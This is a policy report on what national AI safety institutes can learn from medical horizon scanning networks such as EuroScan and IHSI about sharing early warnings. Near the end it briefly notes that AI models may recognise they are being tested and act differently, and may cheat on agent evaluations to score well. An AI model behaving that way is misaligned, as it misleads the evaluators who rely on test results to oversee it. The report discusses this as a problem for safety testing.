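# Lessons from medical horizon scanning networks for sharing intelligence between AI safety institutes

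## How medical horizon scanning networks work

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for developments that may soon matter to a decision maker. In health care, these are mostly new drugs, devices, tests and procedures, and the decision makers are the ministries, insurers and hospitals that will have to pay for them, train staff to use them or turn them down. Publicly funded agencies in Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere have done this work for decades, and since 1999 many of them have shared their findings through the EuroScan network. More recently, governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems and study their risks. These institutes also want to know about dangerous capabilities before they are in wide use, and they have formed their own international network, so they can learn from the health agencies' successes and failures.

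In the health field, an organised scanning service is called an early awareness and alert system. The HTA Glossary defines it as a system that identifies, filters and ranks new technologies (or new uses of old ones), estimates their likely effects on health and health services, and passes the information on. Older documents use the term "early warning". Packer, Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and Simpson (2012), in *The evolution of early awareness and alert methods and systems*, explain that EuroScan's members moved away from that term because many new treatments are welcome and "warning" sounds hostile to them. The members also felt that "horizon scanning" strictly covers only finding the technologies. The glossary still lists both older terms as synonyms.

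### Why health systems want warning

Health systems need to learn about a new drug before it goes on sale so they have time to prepare. Many public payers rely on health technology assessment (HTA), the formal evaluation of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to inform coverage and use, and an assessment takes months to plan and carry out. Price negotiations, new equipment and staff training also take time.

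Payers most often cite the case of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C medicine that reached the market in 2014, rather unexpectedly and at a very high price. *Ready for the future?* (Vogler, 2022), a survey of European scanning systems, describes this as a kind of turning point, because policy makers openly admitted that they had not prepared for it and several governments then asked for a way to learn long in advance what was in the pipeline. Vogler calls this a second birth for horizon scanning, because the idea was already about thirty years old. In the 1980s, the health policy researchers David Banta and Annetine Gelijns had argued that governments should not wait for a technology's consequences before reacting, and had recommended a standing system to warn decision makers in advance.

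Money is only part of the motive for scanning. *Early awareness and alert (EAA) systems*, a set of slides by Packer, the former head of England's scanning centre, lists protecting patients from ineffective or unsafe treatments, updating clinical guidelines on time and directing research better. Packer and colleagues also report objections. An alert system can become another hurdle for a useful invention, and because early evidence about risks and benefits is weak, decision makers may do harm if they treat an alert as a final judgement.

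### The stages of an alert system

*Early awareness and alert systems* (Gutierrez-Ibarluzea, Simpson and Benguria-Arrate, 2012) sets out nine stages of horizon scanning, which EuroScan's members had agreed while writing a shared manual of methods. One agency drafted the manual, the others commented in four rounds, and the network published it in 2009. Shorter accounts combine some of the stages and list five. To see what each stage is for, suppose a small company has a tablet to slow chronic kidney disease and registers a phase II trial, which tests whether a treatment works in a modest number of patients.

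Two of the nine stages come before anyone has heard of the tablet, when the agency settles who its customer is and what that customer will do with the information. A national body that decides which treatments the public health service will pay for, for example, will want the likely launch date, the number of patients and some idea of the price. The American federal system instead existed to guide research funding, and *Horizon Scanning Protocol and Operations Manual* (DeLurio, Erinoff and colleagues, 2015) states that the system did not aim to predict a technology's future use or cost.

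The agency then sets its time horizon, which is how long before a product's launch the customer needs to know about it. According to Vogler, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the health service in England, expects a brief report at least 20 months before launch. The Veneto region of Italy produces three reports on a medicine, 36, 18 and 12 months before its possible European authorisation. The first contains little more than phase II data and a description of the trials under way, and only the last critically compares the medicine with standard treatment. An agency that wants earlier notice therefore has to accept less evidence.

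In the next step, identification, the tablet enters the system as a signal. A signal is a piece of evidence that something new may be coming, recorded before anyone has established its importance. Here it is a line in a public trial register. In the American system, medical librarians scanned such sources daily, along with journals, trade news and company announcements, and had instructions to keep anything they were unsure about. Many agencies search less. When EuroScan surveyed its 20 member systems in 2008–09, 11 searched primary sources on the internet, while 15 relied at least partly on outside suggestions, for example from expert groups or through a web form. Two got information from contact with manufacturers. An agency that relies mainly on suggestions might learn of the kidney tablet only if a specialist mentioned it.

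Filtration removes signals outside the system's remit. An analyst checks whether the tablet is a health technology of the kind the agency covers and whether it is new enough. *EuroScan*, a page by INAHTA, the international network of HTA agencies, gives the usual test. A drug counts as emerging when it is in phase II or phase III trials or awaiting launch, and a device already on the market can still count if it has reached less than 10 percent of its eventual spread. The tablet passes, but it is perhaps four years from launch and there is hardly anything to write about it yet. The American team kept such topics on a tracking list until late-phase results appeared. In this example, the tablet stays on the list for two years, until the company starts a phase III trial, a larger comparison with existing care.

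Prioritisation ranks the remaining signals by their importance to the system's users. Eighteen of the 20 EuroScan systems had criteria for this, most often the number of patients or burden of disease, the likely clinical benefit, the economic impact and the expected speed of adoption. The kidney tablet does well on all of them. A fifth blood pressure pill that works like the other four would pass filtration just as easily but rank near the bottom. Filtration and prioritisation are easy to confuse in practice, and the toolkit's published checklist includes the instruction "define your filtration criteria" under both headings.

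The next step is a written assessment. It is much briefer than a full HTA, often one to four pages, and covers what the tablet does, who might take it, what those patients take now, what the trials have found so far and what the health service might have to change. A kidney specialist then peer-reviews the draft and may point out, for example, that few doctors still prescribe the comparison treatment. Some agencies also invite the company to comment. The agency sends out the finished assessment as an alert, which in this case reaches the payer 22 months before the expected launch, in time to schedule an appraisal. Most of the EuroScan systems sent their reports by email and half put them on a website, but two produced reports for internal use only.

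The ninth stage is updating. If the phase III trial slips by a year, the alert is wrong until somebody corrects it. The American team reviewed every active topic five times a year and archived those that no longer met its criteria. *Mapping horizon scanning systems for medical devices* (Ormstad, Wild and colleagues, 2023) found that most systems monitored trials and regulatory status until a technology reached ordinary practice, but fewer had formal methods for revising earlier reports.

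Drugs are fairly easy to scan for because their makers have to register trials and file with regulators, usually over several years. Devices are harder. Ormstad and colleagues point out that a great many are in development at any time, often at small firms, that nobody can predict when a maker will apply for approval, and that some devices found early never reach that stage.

### EuroScan, from a failed proposal to an association

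The idea of sharing this work across borders is almost as old as the national systems. Simpson, Packer and colleagues (2008), in *Early identification and assessment of new and emerging health technologies*, report that the first attempt, a 1993 proposal to the European Commission's EUR-ASSESS programme for a European identification system, failed. In January 1995 the Danish Hospital Institute brought together 14 people from seven countries to compare national experience. The plan took shape at a larger workshop in Copenhagen in 1997, attended by 27 policy makers and researchers from 12 countries.

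The Copenhagen participants described several levels of ambition. The lowest was a "mail-box" through which agencies would exchange reports they had already produced for their own countries. A more ambitious option was a network with shared briefings and methods, and the most ambitious was a single international centre that would replace the national ones. They recommended starting with the mail-box and moving up gradually. Early in 1998 a working group met with representatives from Denmark, England, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, plus associates from Canada and Switzerland, and agreed to go ahead. By October 1999 EuroScan had been formally established, with by-laws, subscriptions and a secretariat. That December it had ten member agencies from nine countries, all publicly backed and non-profit, as the rules required.

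The network aimed to exchange information on new technologies, improve the sources that members used, share methods of early assessment, and make the results known. The members opened a web-based database in 2001, which held over 1,000 entries by the end of 2007 and almost 3,000 about a decade later, half of them drugs. They also agreed on a common vocabulary, so that an analyst in Oslo could know what a colleague in Ottawa meant by "emerging". By December 2007 the network had 15 member agencies from 13 countries, including Israel, Australia and New Zealand, and had changed the "European" in its full name to "International".

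The agencies did not reach the top level of the Copenhagen scheme. At a review workshop in Stockholm in 2006, participants asked again whether it was time for a common centre, and whether the agencies' funders wanted such different things that a common global system would be impossible. They left the aims and membership criteria unchanged. The last task on the 1999 action plan, to design and implement a permanent system, was still listed as "ongoing".

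In 2016–17 the members turned the network into a legal association, registered in Germany. EuroScan and International HealthTechScan (i-HTS) are best read as two names for this association. *Horizon Scanning A Matter Of Collaboration* (2022), a conference abstract, describes i-HTS as a legal entity created in 2017 on the basis of EuroScan, and INAHTA lists it as "formerly EuroScan". Yet the registered body is still called EuroScan international network e.V. ("e.V." means registered association), and an i-HTS imprint joins the two names with "by". Both names also appear in EuroScan's *Introducing a proposal to form an IG for Implementation research* (2025), a letter to public health researchers. The association's members are now mainly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, with some in the Americas.

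### The other scanning bodies

England has had a national scanning centre since 1998, when a research team at the University of Birmingham took on the work as the National Horizon Scanning Centre. It supplied NICE with topics, ran EuroScan's secretariat and changed its name in 2012 to the Horizon Scanning Research and Intelligence Centre. According to Packer, it identified 5,810 technologies in the five years to 2017, about 70 percent of them drugs and cell therapies. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the government's health research funder, pays for its successor, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University. The Observatory had about 60 staff and was the largest organisation that Ormstad and colleagues examined. Newcastle University (2025) announced a further NIHR award starting in April 2026.

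The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) started the American federal system in November 2010 because it judged that foreign systems did not fit American health care (Federal Register, 2014). ECRI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the system under contract across 14 priority areas such as cancer, dementia and heart disease. The system ended in 2015, and ECRI later built a successor for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which also funds medical research. The successor looks for medical technologies up to three years before they enter routine use.

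The International Horizon Scanning Initiative (IHSI) is the youngest of these bodies and the closest to a joint service. It grew out of Beneluxa, a drug policy alliance of Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland. It began in October 2019 with eight member countries and has since grown to nine. ECRI is the contractor here too. Members receive a shared database of medicines in development and a series of High Impact Reports. The initiative's aims include lower and more transparent prices, according to the page *International Horizon Scanning Initiative* from NCPE, the Irish centre that assesses drugs' value for money.

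### How many countries scan

Few European countries scan systematically. Vogler asked officials responsible for drug pricing and reimbursement about it in 2014, when only 14 countries answered the question, and again in 2019, when she had information on 44 (for 18 of them, it dated from 2018). In 2019, six countries reported systematic use of horizon scanning for at least some new medicines: Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden (for hospital medicines only) and the United Kingdom. Austria, Denmark, France and Ireland had some activity that was not fully part of the health system. The other 34 reported none, although Belgium had plans. Even fewer systems were in place in 2014, when Italy and the United Kingdom had theirs running and Iceland and Norway were still building.

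These figures seem inconsistent with EuroScan's membership. Spain, Finland and Switzerland had member agencies in 2007, but none is among Vogler's ten countries. The wording of her question probably explains much of the discrepancy. She asked pricing officials about scanning for medicines as part of drug policy, so she could easily have missed an HTA agency that scanned mostly for devices. Six is therefore a fair count of the governments that connect scanning to what they pay for drugs, but it is too low as a count of the countries where anybody scans.

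Ormstad and colleagues more recently identified 16 scanning systems worldwide that covered devices. Eleven were active, five of them in Europe. Three had closed in recent years: AHRQ's, an Australian programme for surgical procedures and a Finnish one for hospitals. The total may be somewhat higher, because Ormstad and colleagues did not set out to find every system and left out three organisations that never replied. For medicines in Europe, *Opportunities and Challenges in Cross-Country Collaboration*, a 2024 paper on the Beneluxa alliance, still relied on Vogler's count of six.

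Vogler and the Beneluxa paper both say cost is the likely reason for the low number. Scanning needs skilled people who read a great deal, mostly about things that will never matter to their customer. Most of the systems that Ormstad and colleagues describe had two to six staff, often part-time, and few had their own budget.

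## What national AI institutes share now, and how their problem differs

The nearest counterpart to EuroScan among AI institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their joint publications mostly cover how to test AI systems. They contain much less about what the tests have found, and nothing like EuroScan's database of technologies on their way to market.

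### The AI Network

The members founded the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members plan to share "the most relevant results, as appropriate" from research, and may share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The statement qualifies the other two priorities with "where appropriate". The members did not define "appropriate", so each decides for itself.

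The network also had little formal structure. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the launch, found no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and thought the network was better understood as a gathering than as an organisation. It had no secretariat, whereas EuroScan had one from its formal start. Adan and colleagues proposed creating a secretariat and, later, a clearing house for information. They pointed to the Financial Action Task Force as a model for secure exchange. This intergovernmental body against money laundering helps national financial intelligence units pass information to each other. The network's members have since chosen a coordinator, but their public accounts of their work mention no clearing house.

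That choice came in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from the network's name and made the UK coordinator. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. The founding statement also included helping governments and society understand the risks. A warning service would therefore fit the present mandate less well than the original one, though the new wording doesn't rule it out.

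*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the points the members agreed on at the San Diego talks and the questions they left open. They agreed that evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty and explain the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow. They did not agree on what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. Openness about methods can help other people reproduce a dangerous capability, and the members had no general rule for when that danger outweighs the benefit.

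In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, at about the time they completed their first best-practice guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to define an evaluation's objective, pick suitable benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), make two evaluations comparable, keep logs, find errors, and elicit capabilities (work on a model until it performs as well as it can). The guidance is mainly for third-party evaluators outside government. Three members also published papers on the open questions: Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's on disclosure, and France's on priorities. The network plans to turn next to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

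The members produced this guidance about 20 months after the launch. EuroScan's members opened a common database within two years of founding their network but took ten years to publish their manual of methods. The AI Network has worked in the opposite order. It has shared methods, a higher level of the Copenhagen scheme, and its members have run joint testing exercises, but it has no visible "mail-box" for finished reports.

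### Agreements between pairs of countries

Promises to share information are more specific when only two governments make them. The broadest of these is the UK–US memorandum of 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, lists a common approach to evaluating models, at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, joint technical research and possible staff exchanges. The two institutes also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. Contracts may be the most important limit in practice, because an institute usually sees an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer, which could forbid the institute to pass on the results.

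Both countries have since changed governments and renamed their institutes, but the institutes have continued to cooperate. In 2026 they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The UK–Australia memorandum of 25 May 2026 comes closest to the language of horizon scanning. Its first aim, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), is to share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks, along with best practices for testing. The two countries also plan joint research on ways to measure, test and manage risks. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that they will track how AI systems could aid cyber-attacks and cyber-defence, share research findings and perhaps exchange staff. Australia was still setting up its institute when the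 ministers signed, so most of the information will probably flow from the UK to Australia at first.

Germany is newer still to this work, as its National Security Council decided to found an institute only on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The UK–Germany statement of the same month, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, is more cautious than the Australian memorandum. The two governments will align their research priorities, exchange expertise and share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity, but they do not undertake to share findings about particular models. The statement also acknowledges the EU AI Office's powers under European law, and Germany takes part in the AI Network only through the EU.

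Other pairs of governments have announced similar arrangements. Canada and the UK, for example, announced cooperation between their institutes in an early joint ministerial statement (Government of Canada), and France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development in July 2026, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The UK is a party to all of these arrangements except the Franco-German one and also coordinates the AI Network, so its institute probably hears more from its peers than any other. The published texts do not specify whether it may tell one partner what it has learned from another.

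### What the US institute learns from developers

The US institute gets much of the information a warning network would want first, because American companies build many of the most capable models. It is part of NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

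The U.S. AI Safety Institute relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. Under the first two, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies in close collaboration with the UK institute. So at least at the start, the two governments expected to share some results from American companies' models.

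In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. The government had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

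Some of this testing takes place in classified settings. According to NIST's description of its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But the 2026 agreements also provide for classified testing, and evaluators from across the government can take part through a task force the institute convenes. Few foreign institutes could expect to see the results of the classified tests.

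Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute at the same time, but the two agreements cover different work. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American work as developing better methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately provoke failures and misuse. The British work covers high-risk capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Each institute may therefore learn things about Microsoft's models that the other does not, and the announcement does not specify whether they are allowed to share what they learn.

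The American side has become less transparent since June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an order to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with industry on AI security. The order created a second, classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, under the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies. One of them, the director of the National Security Agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks developers to give it those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with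 no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the order does not publicly define a covered model.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, and Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about it. The pause was either partial or temporary, because NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, as well as the joint work with the UK and new guidance on preparing for incidents. But the recent evaluations it lists are all of Chinese models.

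The rules for testing American models are also not public. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November the Associated Press learned that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) presents as a concern about the institute's independence. The request also gives foreign partners reason to ask who else will read what they send to the institute.

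### What has no public channel

The institutes share their testing methods openly and publish the results of some joint tests. In their bilateral agreements, they also promise to share research findings and information on emerging capabilities. None of the published documents describes a common register of unpublished risk signals. Such a register would let an analyst in Tokyo record worrying model behaviour from a test and find out within a day whether anyone in Ottawa or Paris had seen the same.

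Adan and colleagues expected the institutes to find some kinds of information much easier to share than others. They considered it low-risk to share lessons about setting up an institute, choices of which models to test, evaluation software and definitions of an AI incident. They thought institutes would hesitate to share test results that touch on national security, details of a model's architecture and the better techniques for eliciting capabilities. Since then, the AI Network has mostly published the low-risk kinds.

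A register of early signals also differs from an incident reporting scheme. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety-relevant knowledge in several directions, aimed at prevention. An institute that notices an odd test result has no incident to report, and might reasonably wait to share the result until it understands it better.

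The institutes may have a private channel even though they have no public one. Staff who have worked on joint tests presumably call each other. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Adan and colleagues thought that institutes with such existing relationships might be the best ones to share methods for national security testing. If these four countries share signals privately, the other six members of the AI Network may never see them. It is unclear from the public record whether this happens, what the developers' contracts allow, or whether the reorganisation in Washington has changed what the British institute receives.

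### How the AI problem differs from the medical one

AI institutes mostly lack the conditions under which the health agencies worked, though they could copy EuroScan's database easily enough. Six differences each weaken a particular lesson from the medical experience.

**Public notice.** Nobody keeps a register of AI models in development comparable to the public registers of drug trials. NICE expects 20 months' notice of a new medicine, while the American order asks developers for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to its first outside users. Foreign institutes may get no notice at all of a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This weakens the lesson that a few analysts can find most of what is coming by reading public sources diligently. Medical devices are a better comparison than drugs, because agencies find devices hard to spot for some of the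 same reasons.

**Speed.** Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The American health scanning system ran five reviews a year, about 73 days apart, so a model could be released and replaced between two reviews. The medical routine of drafting a report, sending it to a specialist for peer review and updating it on a schedule is therefore a poor guide for alerts about individual models. It may still suit alerts about a type of capability, such as finding flaws in software, because such alerts stay relevant from one model to the next.

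Some findings about AI models are information hazards, meaning true information that can enable harm when it spreads. For example, a reader who learns which technique gets a model to help with a cyber-attack may be able to repeat it, whereas learning that a new kidney tablet works well gives a reader no way to do harm. The health agencies found that circulating reports widely was inexpensive and mostly beneficial. That lesson applies to AI methods and to many ordinary test results, but it cannot simply be extended to the findings that would be most urgent. Some of those agencies did keep their reports private, but they did not have to fear that a leaked report would serve as instructions for causing harm.

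**Voluntary access.** Few health agencies got their information from manufacturers, so most could share what they found without asking a company. AI institutes depend on developers for early access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to sign testing agreements if they know the results will be shared more widely. Health agencies also have leverage over companies that AI institutes mostly lack, because drug makers need the public payer as a customer. The US institute has a little of this leverage through an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy, and the EU AI Office has legal powers. For other institutes, applying the lesson that members should share by default carries the risk that developers will respond by refusing access.

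Rivalry between states makes sharing harder for AI institutes than it was for health ministries. Denmark was not harmed when Spain learned about an expensive new medicine, because both were buyers with similar interests, and any opponent they had was the manufacturer. AI developers, however, are often national assets. NIST's description of the US institute's mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. An American official who found something alarming in an American model would have to consider that warning Brussels could lead to such regulation. Institutes may also hold back techniques that could help a rival build more powerful systems. The AI Network can hardly widen its membership steadily as EuroScan did, because the most important country outside it is China, whose models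 some members are assessing as possible threats.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It may also find a way to score well without doing the task. The US institute has published research on models that cheat in agent evaluations, and Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody was sure how well test results carried over to the real world. In medicine, evidence usually becomes firmer between phase II and phase III, so a scanner can drop a topic with some confidence when the trials disappoint. An AI institute whose tests find nothing has a weaker reason to archive the signal. If a second institute ran similar tests and agrees, its agreement adds less than it seems to, because the model could have recognised both tests.

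## Deciding which work to do jointly

Governments that set up a warning network have to decide what it is for, who may join, and how much work each country will stop doing for itself. The last decision is the hardest, because an agency saves staff time only if it relies on someone else for work it used to do. EuroScan's members never fully relied on each other in this way. The governments behind IHSI did share the work, by paying a contractor to search for all of them. The AI institutes have tested models together several times, but little public evidence suggests that any of them has given up work because a partner was already doing it.

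### Why EuroScan began with a mail-box

The levels of collaboration that the Copenhagen participants described in 1997 differ mainly in how much an agency has to depend on others. An agency that uses only a "mail-box" still does its own scanning for its government, so its work doesn't depend on foreign reports being timely or useful. In a network with shared briefings and methods, colleagues abroad write some of the briefings that an agency's ministry will read, and the agency has to adapt its procedures to the shared methods. With a single international centre, a government would have had no staff of its own to notice what the centre missed.

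The agencies had practical reasons to start by just exchanging information. They had already written their reports, so sharing them took little effort. They had no common vocabulary or method yet, the 1993 proposal had failed, and Simpson and colleagues report that the participants thought even their own plans were ambitious. Members first exchanged information on paper at their meetings, then by email, and built the database only after this trial.

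Even this modest arrangement helped. Members found that belonging to an international network made their work more credible at home, and agencies with few staff could draw on what others had done. But a mail-box does not push its users towards the next level, because an agency that already receives its colleagues' reports for a subscription fee has little reason to give up any of its own work.

### Who could join, and what they disagreed about

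EuroScan admitted agencies rather than countries, so a country with several scanning programmes could have several members. By 2007 Spain had three, including regional agencies for Andalusia and the Basque Country, and France had two, one of them from the public hospitals of Paris. An applicant needed a substantial programme for finding and assessing new technologies early, and a continuing, officially recognised role in relation to a national or regional government. It also had to be non-profit and get at least half its funding from public sources. These rules kept out manufacturers and commercial consultancies, which might have joined to learn what payers thought of a product. They also kept out governments that had no scanning programme and so nothing to exchange.

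The AI Network admits governments and began without a formal admission procedure. A test like EuroScan's, under which applicants must have a working programme, would make exchanges more equal, but it might exclude some of the countries that the founding statement was meant to bring in.

The rules did not prevent friction among the members EuroScan admitted. At the Stockholm workshop of 2006, participants asked whether there should be different levels of membership, depending on how much an agency contributed to the network and used it. They also asked who the database was for, and who owned it and the information in it, five years after it had opened. The members later accepted that agencies contribute in different ways and that database entries were not the only measure of contribution. At the same time, they reviewed the database to get more out of the agencies that entered little. Simpson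 and colleagues record no answer to the ownership question.

Much of the difficulty came from customers who wanted different things. In England, the national scanning centre supplied much of NICE's list of treatments to appraise. In the Basque Country, the health service let a few hospitals use a promising technology under controlled conditions and monitored the results, and since 2004 a law had governed this for everything except drugs. In Canada, federal, provincial and territorial authorities all made decisions, and the national agency could not easily measure whether its bulletins influenced any of them. A report written for one of these customers would have been of limited use to the other two, although all three needed somebody to notice the technology first.

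### Too few staff to collaborate

EuroScan asked its members about collaboration again between December 2011 and May 2013, through a questionnaire, telephone interviews and a final round of corrections. Fifteen of the 17 agencies gave enough information to include. They had the equivalent of 0.15 to 21.5 full-time posts for scanning, and almost half had fewer than two. An agency with fewer than two posts can hardly spare someone one day a week to enter records for colleagues abroad, even if it would benefit from their records.

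Seven of the agencies worked with other scanning bodies on specific tasks beyond the network's general exchange, such as identifying technologies or writing assessments. Among those that did not, four cited a lack of money or staff, three had found no opportunity, and three considered their own methods too particular. One agency each mentioned language, a different focus and customer demands. Many also reported that their position was unstable or that policy makers at home did not fully support their work. Staff numbers changed as a result, which made it hard to sustain joint projects that needed the same people for several years.

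The same shortage affected the database. Eleven of the 15 agencies used it, and each entered between 5 and 100 percent of its 2012 output. Researchers who analysed the entries found that four agencies had supplied 81 percent of the technologies. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what the technology was for.

The database shows which members entered records, but this concentration makes it poor evidence of how much members duplicated each other's searches. Fourteen of the 15 surveyed agencies covered every area of disease, so they must often have come across the same drugs. But an agency that found a drug already in the database may have seen no point in recording it again, and an agency that entered nothing left no trace of its searches. A shared register of AI signals would have the same gap unless a second institute could easily add its name to an existing record.

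After the survey, the members judged identification the easiest stage to share formally. That makes sense, because a new drug is the same in Oslo and Madrid, whatever each health service decides to do about it. Yet they did not set up a joint search. A lack of trust may be an important reason, although no agency mentioned it as a barrier. If one agency searched the trial registers for everybody and another read the trade press, each would depend on the other to do its own job, and an agency with a contract to warn its ministry could no longer be sure of fulfilling it.

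### The Belgian proposal for a joint system

In 2017 the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre (KCE), a public research body, proposed a way round this problem in its design for a joint scanning system for medicines. Beneluxa, which had four members before Ireland joined, had requested the design. *Horizon scanning for pharmaceuticals* (Lepage-Nefkens, Douw et al., 2017) compared eight existing systems and found that they differed in scope, timing and ranking, because some served price negotiators and others served hospital managers or budget planners. In the identification stage, however, they all needed data on new medicines that might have a large impact.

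Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues therefore divided the work at that point. A central unit would search the sources, maintain the database and do the initial filtering, using a scope that the countries had agreed on. Each country would then prioritise the results itself. Countries could start from common criteria, but a ministry preparing for price negotiations would give more weight to cost than one planning hospital services. Each country would also appoint a national expert to collect local facts, such as the number of patients and their current treatment, and to take the results to decision makers. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues warned that the joint system would become irrelevant after a while if countries had no systematic way of using its output.

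After ranking the medicines separately, the countries would compare their lists, perhaps twice a year. If several countries had picked the same medicine, they could assess it or negotiate its price together. So they would not have to agree on priorities beforehand, which EuroScan's members had doubted they could ever do.

The proposal's preferred central unit was a third party, such as a university, a non-profit agency or a consultancy, which the countries would appoint for at least five years through a European tender. The alternative was to lend staff from each country to an international office, which Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues expected to cause logistical or political trouble. They also wanted the unit to do its own searches, because a system that recycles other agencies' reports depends on the quality and timing of those reports. A contractor can still fail, but the governments paying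 it can hold it to its obligations, which EuroScan's members could not do with one another.

Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues estimated that the unit would need eight to ten full-time staff, including a medical librarian, a pharmacologist, an analyst with medical training, two analysts who knew health economics or HTA, and people to manage the data, the software and the contacts with companies. Subscriptions and premises would be extra. They left the governments to work out the cost in euros. Split equally among four countries, the staff comes to between two and two and a half posts each. Almost half of EuroScan's agencies had fewer staff than that, but each country would get the work of a specialised team that none of the small agencies could have assembled. Every country would still need its national expert, which reduces the saving.

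The unit would need further money to start up, for software, training and a good deal of travel and persuasion. Building a first database from scratch could take up to six months, so the unit might begin with an existing system's database. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute in Austria had already offered its list of about 273 cancer drugs. A pilot phase of about a year and a half would follow.

KCE also tried out part of the national work in Belgium, and the results suggest that a central unit could not easily take it over. The researchers approached three medical societies for specialists' comments on how new medicines would fit into Belgian care. None replied at first, and two agreed to help only after KCE staff contacted members of their boards.

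### One contractor and nine paying members

IHSI, which started small, follows this design fairly closely. KCE's *Horizon scanning* (2017), a press release on the proposal, reports that Belgium first approached the Netherlands because both went through much the same procedures for every new medicine. Luxembourg and then Austria asked to join. In June 2017, the four governments presented their plan for joint scanning to many EU members and several other countries. According to the Beneluxa Initiative's *Horizon Scanning*, they wanted as many participants as possible and did not require them to join Beneluxa's other work.

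The resulting organisation, IHSI, is a non-profit based in Belgium. Eubelius, the law firm that helped to establish it, explains in *IHSI runner-up for European Innovation Procurement Award for its horizon scanning system* that IHSI manages the system, while a private partner chosen through a public tender develops it and supplies the data. ECRI won the tender and announced a multi-year contract to build and maintain the database (ECRI, 2021). Representatives of the member countries sit on IHSI's board and executive committee, so the customers direct the work and ECRI does the searching.

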